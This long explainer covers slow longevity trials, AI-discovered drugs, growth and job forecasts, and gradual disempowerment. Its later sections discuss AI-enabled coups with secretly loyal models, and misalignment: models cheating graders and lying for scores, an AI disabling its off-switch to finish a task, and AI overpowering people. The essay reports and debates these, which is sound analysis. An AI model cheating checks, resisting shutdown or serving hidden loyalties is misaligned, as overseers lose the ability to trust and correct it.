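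A drug that immediately cut everyone's risk of death by a fifth would be fairly slow to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial would need roughly 630 deaths. About 2.2% of US men aged 70 die each year, and the rate rises with age, so researchers would have to follow about 5,400 of them for five years, or around 30,000 for one year.

Slower ageing is harder to detect, even if the eventual benefit is enormous. If men started taking a drug at age 70 that halved the rate at which their risk of death rises, their risk would be only about 4% lower than that of other men their age after one year, 19% lower after five years and 35% lower after ten. Extra computing power cannot shorten this wait, because both groups have to grow older before their death rates diverge. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without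 yet knowing that they had.

His argument works much better for rejuvenation, meaning treatment that repairs existing damage. A therapy that gave men of 70 the death rate of men of 50 would cut their risk of dying by about 82%, and a trial of roughly a thousand people could detect this in about a year. Doctors would still need to watch for delayed harms such as tumours.

### How AI-discovered drugs are doing

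CNA reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in human trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most are at an early stage. The data company PitchBook has compared the results of companies built around AI with those of the whole industry. BioSpace gives PitchBook's figures from late 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a higher phase 2 figure from November 2026.

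| Phase | AI-focused companies | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 40%, later 45% | 29% |

If such results persist, PitchBook expects the chance of approval for a drug entering trials to rise from about 8% to 18%. But its first analysis covered only ten completed trials. Even if all ten had been phase 2 trials and four had succeeded, ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would do at least as well by luck about one time in three.

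The advantage is larger in phase 1, which mainly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule. AI is good at predicting the properties of molecules, so there is reason to expect an advantage there. Phase 2 tests whether the theory about the disease was right. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage may not last, citing a Verge Genomics drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. AI had identified the candidate, but it got no further than an early trial. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, report that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

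Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI's ability to find new biology as well as new molecules. Insilico Medicine developed the pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. AI proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that Insilico went from target to candidate drug in 18 months, instead of the usual three to four years.

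In a phase 2a trial, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The gain is promising because the disease normally gets worse, but 71 patients divided between several groups are too few to estimate the size of the benefit confidently, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether it lasts.

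The first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will follow about 320 people in China for a year each, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. The trial will therefore take about twice as long as finding the drug did.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the furthest along in development of the drugs that are arguably "AI-discovered". Its owner, Takeda, says the FDA has accepted it for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that 61% and 52% of patients in the two trials had at least a 90% improvement on zasocitinib, compared with about 16% on apremilast,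 an existing pill.

Approval of the drug would be a success for computer-aided chemistry, but weak evidence that AI can work out how to treat a disease. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that scientists already knew. Its head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". The timeline was also fairly ordinary. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had been working on such a drug for a decade when its phase 2 trial succeeded in 2022, and the FDA's decision will come more than four years after that result.

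AI has also contributed to research more closely related to ageing. In August 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised language model had redesigned two of the proteins scientists use to turn adult cells into stem cells. The companies said that in laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural proteins. More efficient proteins could be very useful for growing replacement tissue. But the harder problem in rejuvenating a living body is stopping the process in time, and an experiment in dishes cannot show that the new proteins make this easier.

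### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its biology laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 software agents running on Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked out 20 that deserved attention, a task that Anthropic said would take an expert weeks or months.

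One AI agent noticed a series of short, repeating DNA sequences in some viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so Amodei suggested that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Nobody yet knows what it does. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them.

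Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". His group had not published its work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with the model in the process. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions.

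Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It said Claude's main contribution was recognising the repeated array and the associated protein. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said his group had done that more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

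Two groups can easily find the same pattern in public databases, so the overlap alone proves little. Outsiders would need to inspect the training data to settle the matter. If Anthropic is right, its agents quickly reached a result that had taken specialists years, which supports Amodei's claim that there are important discoveries no one has noticed yet. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the episode shows much less about AI's ability to make discoveries. Either way, the agents produced a lead in 21 hours, but finding out what the system does, and whether it could edit human genes safely, will require the same slow laboratory work as before.

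### Whether biology has enough data

Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the internet. Biology has no comparable dataset. It has plenty of measurements, but many are noisy, come from different laboratories using different methods, or show that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. Primack and Rychlewski quote the biotech writer Derek Lowe, who says nobody knows how to clean up the existing cell data for AI, or even whether that is possible. Matt Truppo, who leads AI strategy for research at Sanofi, told CNA that without data to train on, a model "breaks down very quickly".

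AlphaFold succeeded partly because its problem was unusually well suited to AI. Scientists had spent decades determining the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins by experiment, and every prediction could be checked against a definite answer. There is no similar archive of what happens to people who take different treatments for ageing, and following each person would take decades.

Amodei replies that it is a mistake to treat AI only as a tool for analysing data that someone else has collected. A virtual biologist could decide which measurements were missing, invent instruments to make them and run the experiments. He points out that new measurement methods produced much of biology's past progress. This is a good answer for research on cells and molecules, where experiments are quick and scientists can run many at once, but much of the delay would remain in studying effects on human lifespan.

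Automated laboratories can carry out experiments chosen by AI models. The AI company Owkin describes a "lab-in-the-loop", in which a model proposes an experiment, receives the result and uses it to choose the next one. Bristol Myers Squibb also plans to connect its models to laboratory automation. Robots can work all night and run thousands of tests at once, but they can't make cells divide faster. Results in cells may also not hold in patients, so Owkin starts with patient data from more than 800 hospitals. In R&D World's *Only 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials get approved*, Owkin's head of product, Jonas Béal, says new ideas are now easy and cheap to find, but validating them is expensive and slow.

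Simulation could in principle avoid the wait by calculating what a drug would do over thirty years in a virtual patient. But researchers have to build a simulation from real results, then check its predictions against more of them before they can trust it. Simulations will therefore be least reliable for treatments unlike any that people have taken before, including most of those that might radically extend life. A less ambitious simulation could still be valuable. If it identified half of the drugs that would fail in phase 2, companies could skip those trials and spend the money on better candidates.

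Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker may be the most important requirement for ageing research. Doctors already accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug will prevent strokes. If a blood test could show within months that someone was ageing more slowly, researchers could try many treatments in the time one survival trial now takes. He adds that the test must keep working once researchers start designing drugs to improve its results, which epigenetic clocks may not do.

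Researchers need at least one long trial to establish that a test is reliable, because they have to show that people whose results improve under treatment live longer. Researchers could save some time by trying candidate tests on blood stored from completed trials of drugs that reduced deaths. But those drugs mostly worked by preventing particular diseases, so a test that predicted their benefits might still fail for a drug that slowed ageing.

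Reforming clinical trials would help with delays that are not biological. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that trials cost the most in phases 2 and 3, when companies must negotiate with hundreds of sites, enrol patients and monitor data. He expects AI to handle the paperwork but not to solve these larger problems. Governments could shorten some of the delays with standard contracts or shared networks of trial sites, whether or not AI improves further.

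The Covid vaccines show how fast a well-funded trial can be when regulators cooperate. But those trials were also fast because the virus was spreading so widely that, within months, enough unvaccinated volunteers had caught it for researchers to see a difference between them and the vaccinated group. No reform can reproduce that advantage in trials of treatments for ageing.

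## Economic growth, jobs and human influence

Faster discovery shortens drug development only until clinical trials become the main delay. Many economists expect the same pattern across the economy, with AI making some work extremely cheap while the remaining work limits output. The hope of abundance and the fear of redundancy both come from the prospect of machines replacing human labour. If each product needs less human work, the economy can produce much more, but employers may need far fewer people.

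### What happens if half of all work becomes free

Economists often treat an economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing contracts or laying bricks, that either people or machines can do. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and every product needs equal amounts of desk work and manual work, so 50 people do each. AI then starts doing all the desk work for free.

If no one joins the manual workers, output does not rise, because each product still needs as much manual work as before. If the fifty former desk workers retrain for manual work, a hundred people do it and output doubles. However good AI becomes at desk work, output cannot rise further until machines take over some of the manual work too.

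This example assumes fixed proportions. In reality, people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure how readily they do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. In the example it is zero. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, sets out a more general model that he developed with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. If a share β of all tasks becomes free and the displaced workers move to the others, the model implies that output grows by a factor of:

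(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

The formula applies when σ is below 1, meaning that the tasks complement each other. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay put | Half of tasks free, workers move | 90% of tasks free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 100 |

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.5, though published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Freeing half of all tasks would roughly double output if the elasticity is close to zero, or if it is 0.5 and the displaced workers have not yet found other work. If the elasticity is above 1, the remaining tasks would not limit output in this way.

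Workers as a group do well in the example. The automated half of the work is free, so all spending goes to the people who do the other half, and average pay rises as much as output. Jones cites radiologists as workers whose wages can stay high, at least for a while, because they still do the parts of the job that AI cannot.

But a desk worker who can't retrain loses their income. And if machines learn the last tasks that still need people, output no longer depends on how many people work, and no employer has a reason to pay someone more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job.

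Automation usually happens gradually. In Jones's model, if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth eventually settles at that fraction divided by (1 − σ). If the elasticity σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth, about what the United States has averaged for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers. Growth of 10% would require machines to take over about 5% of the remaining tasks every year.

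Computers show that a technology can spread everywhere without dominating the economy. Their price fell so fast that, by Jones's figures, information technology has stayed at roughly 2–3% of US GDP since 1985.

### Why growth forecasts differ so widely

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of about 14% per task gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade.

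Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger inputs into the same formula and reached a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that the two forecasts differ because of these inputs. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots and from estimates of what would be profitable at the time, so his 4.6% now looks low. He was more convincing when he warned that the measured savings came mostly from easy tasks, and that AI would save less on work that depends heavily on context.

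Korinek and colleagues run a single model of the US economy under three scenarios to 2030, without saying how likely each one is. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which make up about 62% of US employment. Some of the results in the table come from Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
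|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | Little change | About 56% | About 45% |
| Employment in cognitive jobs | Little change | −3.9% | −21.5% |

The modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, yet output rises by a third instead of doubling or quadrupling. This is mainly because the work becomes cheaper but not free. AI also does only about 30% of all work, and displaced workers take time to find other jobs. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, halving the cost of 30% of tasks would raise output by about 20%.

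In the extreme scenario, workers receive a smaller share of a larger economy, so their total income is about what it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are about a third higher, because AI has made the rest of the economy more productive. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9%.

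Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP could keep cognitive workers' incomes at their no-AI level and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare combined. They add that no earlier technological change brought compensation on this scale. Their model leaves out robotics and most of the feedback from AI speeding up research, so its extreme scenario is not an upper limit.

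Forecasts of explosive growth usually assume that machines will eventually do every task, including building more machines. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, but this limit disappears if machines can do all the work themselves.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that it is hard to describe full automation without explosive growth, unless automation takes a very long time. In its example, full automation makes an economy 100 times larger. Over ten years, this would add about 58% a year to output, but over a century it would add less than 5% a year. A slow transition would require some tasks to be easy to automate and others to need many orders of magnitude more computing power. This is plausible, since AI now writes software well but robots still struggle with ordinary housework.

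Laws could slow automation too. The growth model *GATE* (2025) includes several bottlenecks, but its developers acknowledge that it leaves out rules that might reserve some occupations, such as judge or lawyer, for people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes competing results on how much bottlenecks matter. In its account of work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, human labour that improves slowly holds back growth even when AI automates both production and research. In another 2026 model it describes, growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough.

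Economists mostly doubt explosive growth even when they assume very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and AI experts about the US economy, and their answers implied growth similar to today's. When told to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected about 10 million fewer jobs and the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of all wealth. Much of economists' disagreement with AI companies is therefore about how economies work, which better AI models would not settle.

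### The AI 2040 forecast

*AI 2040* describes some of the fastest growth among the detailed scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, published it in July 2026. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, because it describes what might follow if the United States and China agreed to delay superintelligence.

Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* gives the main economic figures as 50% real growth in 2032, an average of 100% a year through 2037, and employment falling to 12%. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports employment of 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038, so the 12% may belong to a later year or an earlier version of the text. For comparison, about 60% of American adults have a job today. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts growth at about 85% by 2032–33, with governments limiting it.

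In the scenario, fees for permits to own AI chips and robots replace the lost wages. They pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, while people in other countries receive an average of only $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The scenario presents this gap as a concession to political reality and describes its economic model as uncertain.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest checking forecasts like these by asking how much richer people would be at the end. An economy growing by 4.7% a year would double in 15 years, which would already be remarkable. One that doubled every year from 2033 to 2037 would reach 32 times its original size in five years.

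Moll and Imas, both economists, expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast and accept that standard growth theory allows such numbers. They argue that the numbers depend on several conditions holding together:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines can make, instead of on land, personal care or other things that stay scarce.
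- Someone has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to expect this and invest.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research and produce explosive technological progress.

They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033. Economists quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* add that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

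James Pethokoukis, who writes *Faster, Please!*, expects AGI but calls the economy described in *AI 2040* absurd, partly because voters would not accept it. He notes that Rhode Island recently regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

The lack of a precedent is a weak objection, because no past economy had machines that could do nearly everything. The time needed for construction is a stronger objection. In the scenario, AI and robots go from doing about 20% of all work, by value, in 2032 to about 85% in 2035, which means taking over more than 40% of the remaining human work every year. At that speed, Jones's formula gives growth of well over 100% a year, although it strictly applies only once machines already do most tasks. The growth is therefore not absurd if one accepts the pace of automation. But that pace is much harder to believe, because factories would have to build enormous numbers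 of capable robots within about three years.

### Evidence from jobs and companies

Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "relatively muted". They point out that this would be true whether the effects stay small or have barely begun. In all three of their scenarios, almost all the change comes after 2027.

The most discussed warning sign concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The economists found no widespread displacement of workers.

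Payroll records are much more reliable than managers' opinions of what AI has done. The researchers could also compare different jobs at the same company, so the gap does not just reflect some companies doing badly. But nobody assigned AI to occupations at random, so something else may have affected the same jobs.

Remote work is one possible explanation. Most of the exposed jobs are desk jobs that people can do from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners when there are no experienced colleagues in the office to train them. The 2025 paper found a similar pattern after excluding jobs suited to remote work, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Higher interest rates may also have hit some desk jobs harder than others. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that would not mean 19% of young people were out of work, because some of them will have found jobs in other occupations.

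Research on programmers shows why large gains on one task may add little to final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The task model predicts this if testing, design and deciding what to build have become the bottlenecks. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a company's internal software may save it a lot of money without being downloaded. Firms may also need several years to reorganise around AI-assisted coding, as factories did with electric motors.

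In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own answers, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether a small effect has become a large one. Competition may also force firms to pass savings from AI on to customers, who would benefit without any rise in profits.

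Workers' share of US income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Comparing this with the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model does not show how much of the extreme scenario has already happened, because official series define labour income differently, for example in how they count the self-employed. The share was also falling long before companies used AI widely.

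### From lost wages to lost influence

If employers stop needing people, the loss of influence may matter more than the loss of income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence simply because they are needed, since a government that lets its workers starve will soon have no tax revenue and no army.

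The argument is roughly that AI will become better and cheaper than people at most work, including management and administration. Firms and governments that keep people in charge would fall behind those that do not, so even reluctant ones would delegate to AI. Wages would shrink, and people would have less power as consumers and strikers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

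This sequence could occur without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone, even if each did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, and more and more of what it produces serves purposes that have little to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

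The early steps have the most support, since competition clearly pushes firms to adopt cheaper methods. The step from lost wages to lost political influence is less certain. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, though later researchers have disputed whether oil is the cause. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing work.

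Pensioners are another counterexample. Few of them work, but politicians in most democracies are very careful not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's labour, including that of the police and soldiers who would have to enforce any attempt to ignore an election. No society has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's labour is needed.

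Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, raises the same doubt about a world of 20–30% growth and double-digit unemployment. The speed of the change may matter as much as the final state, because legislatures would have only a few years to replace wages as people's main source of income.

### How a small group could seize power

People could also lose their influence suddenly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove one of the oldest checks on would-be dictators, their need for other people's cooperation. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that ran weapons, surveillance and administration might obey whoever controlled them.

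Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might secretly train the company's models to be loyal to them, and that loyalty could pass unnoticed into later models and government systems. A small group might have sole access to the best AI for long enough to outplan everyone else. This last route is more likely if one company gets far ahead by using AI to speed up AI research.

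This route needs fewer economic changes than gradual disempowerment. Most people could still have jobs when it happened, since only the armed forces and a few government offices would have to depend on AI. To prevent it, outside experts could inspect how companies train their models and look for hidden loyalties, and *AI 2040* recommends making almost all AI research public partly for this reason. Armed forces could also require several people to approve important orders. These measures would do little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone plotting it.

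Reducing one of these dangers can also increase the other. A government that took central control of AI to protect people's jobs and incomes would create the concentration of power that someone planning a coup would want. Spreading AI among many competing companies makes a coup harder, but it strengthens the competition that, in Kulveit and colleagues' account, pushes people out of decision-making.

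### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose their influence so quietly. He argues that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as almost passive. People who see a threat organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, and so may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

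He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely. He expects reversals, sudden breaks and possibly violent conflict. Some of this could start before very advanced AI exists, because people will react to what they think is coming.

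This is a good objection to the claim that the decline would be smooth, but a less persuasive reason to expect a good outcome. The English machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Workers gained more in the later nineteenth century through unions and the vote, when employers and armies needed them. Strikes would be much less effective if AI could quickly replace the strikers.

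National differences help only if a country that keeps people in charge can prosper alongside countries that do not. Trade may allow this, since a country does not have to be the most efficient to live well. Military competition makes it harder, because if armies that wait for human decisions lose to armies that do not, even a government with strong public support for human control would be under pressure to give it up. Jedlička's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues seems to depend mostly on this point.

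### What early evidence would look like

The growth forecasts are the easiest to check. If AI can do most desk work but US growth still stays near 2% into the early 2030s, the economists who stress bottlenecks will have been right. Growth above 5% for several years would suggest that they underestimated how quickly machines can take over the remaining tasks.

The most informative sign about jobs would be the gap for young workers spreading to experienced ones. So far the gap could mean only that employers have stopped hiring beginners, though even that might do lasting damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will make those skills worthless, and an industry that trains no beginners will later be short of experts and have to rely on AI.

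Workers' share of income should fall by about one percentage point a year in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, and by three or four points a year in the extreme one. Researchers would have to track the share in a single statistical series and check whether total wages are falling or only growing more slowly than profits. If the share stayed stable while AI took over much more work, that would be good evidence that workers were not becoming redundant.

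Loss of human influence is harder to measure. Warning signs might include governments drawing most of their revenue from a few AI companies, strikes no longer winning concessions, or a single office controlling the armed forces' AI systems. Generous public incomes funded by new taxes on AI profits would be reassuring if voters could still change the terms at the next election, but much less so if the payments depended on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI systems.

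Relative disempowerment could be especially easy to miss, because GDP and household incomes might be rising while it happens. A tax office or bank could test for it by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether its staff could still do the work.

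## Loss of control and human extinction

People could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A more familiar fear is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Misalignment could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. A system's "goal" here means only the outcome that its behaviour reliably steers towards.

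Three works contain most of the argument. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the basic logic in 2014. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the most pessimistic version. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, brought it up to date in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. The argument has five premises:

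1. Companies will build AI systems that are much better than people at almost everything. Christiano thinks this could happen within a year.
2. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, which does not guarantee the goals that developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares put this at the centre of their case.
3. Many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources and continued operation. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.
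4. Such systems could overpower people who resisted them. Christiano spent much of his second lecture on how.
5. Correction would come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try.

Together, these premises imply a permanent loss of control. The argument for extinction needs a further step, since AI systems that had taken control might let people live.

### Whether AI will become capable enough

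Christiano's evidence for the first premise is mostly about the speed of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40%. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and that research on AI itself could be next. He also complained that companies hold the most important data. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

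An essay in Persuasion objects that intelligence is a collection of different abilities that no single scale can measure. For example, a program that passes the bar exam is not necessarily a competent lawyer. The essay also questions, as Thorstad does, whether AI can keep improving itself without limit.

Both points are fair, but the premise still holds. To be dangerous, AI needs to be very good at particular things, such as breaking into computers, planning and persuading people, but it does not need a high score on a universal scale of intelligence. Progress could also stop at a level far above human ability. The objection weakens Christiano's timetable more, because freelance jobs and mathematical proofs are much easier to check than most of what governments and armies do.

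### Why training may not produce the intended goals

A language model consists of an enormous set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the model's output scores better. Soares describes such a system as "grown" rather than built. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers but not how the finished numbers produce a conversation. If the model threatens someone, they cannot find a faulty line of code and delete it.

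Different goals can earn the same score. A model that tries to solve a problem and one that tries to make the grader record a solution will behave identically until it becomes possible to pass by cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. This gave humans a taste for sweetness, which people now satisfy with artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

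Christiano argues that present training methods already produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave perhaps the best reply in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Evolution could shape human desires only indirectly, through genes, but developers can adjust every number in a model, immediately reward or penalise its behaviour, and test it in thousands of invented situations. Models also learn from human writing, so they are good at interpreting what people mean, and today's assistants usually do what people ask.

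But a system can understand an instruction without following it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, worries mainly about generalisation. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, he writes that as models become smarter, they meet situations less and less like those in training, and the values they learned may not carry over. The dispute is about how far good behaviour in familiar situations extends to unfamiliar ones.

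The second premise is only that training doesn't guarantee the intended goals, which hardly anyone disputes. Yudkowsky and Soares need the much stronger claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly have the wrong goals. The comparison with evolution illustrates that possibility but doesn't establish how likely it is, because AI companies are deliberately trying to instil particular values and have more control than evolution did.

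### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, even a trivial one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever the goal, certain intermediate aims would usually help the system achieve it. He listed preserving itself, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources.

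A simple calculation shows why an AI system might try to preserve itself. Suppose a system will finish its task unless someone switches it off first, and there is a 5% chance of that. If it can disable the switch without hindering the task, its chance of success rises from 95% to 100%, whether the task is curing cancer or counting grains of sand. A system that also gives weight to leaving the switch alone will do so as long as it considers interfering worse than losing 5% of the task's value. Designing such a system is possible in principle, but the weight has to be large enough even when the task is extremely important.

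The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which actions agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to prefer, and found a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping their desires unchanged and keeping options open. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including gathering resources, and concluded that the argument at best weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

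A defender of the premise can answer that companies do not choose AI agents' goals at random. They train agents to persist with long, difficult tasks, and extra computing power and access to other machines often help with these. Agents could therefore learn to acquire such resources directly, even if rationality alone does not require it. This is a good answer, but it makes the danger depend on training methods, which companies can change.

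### Whether AI could overpower people

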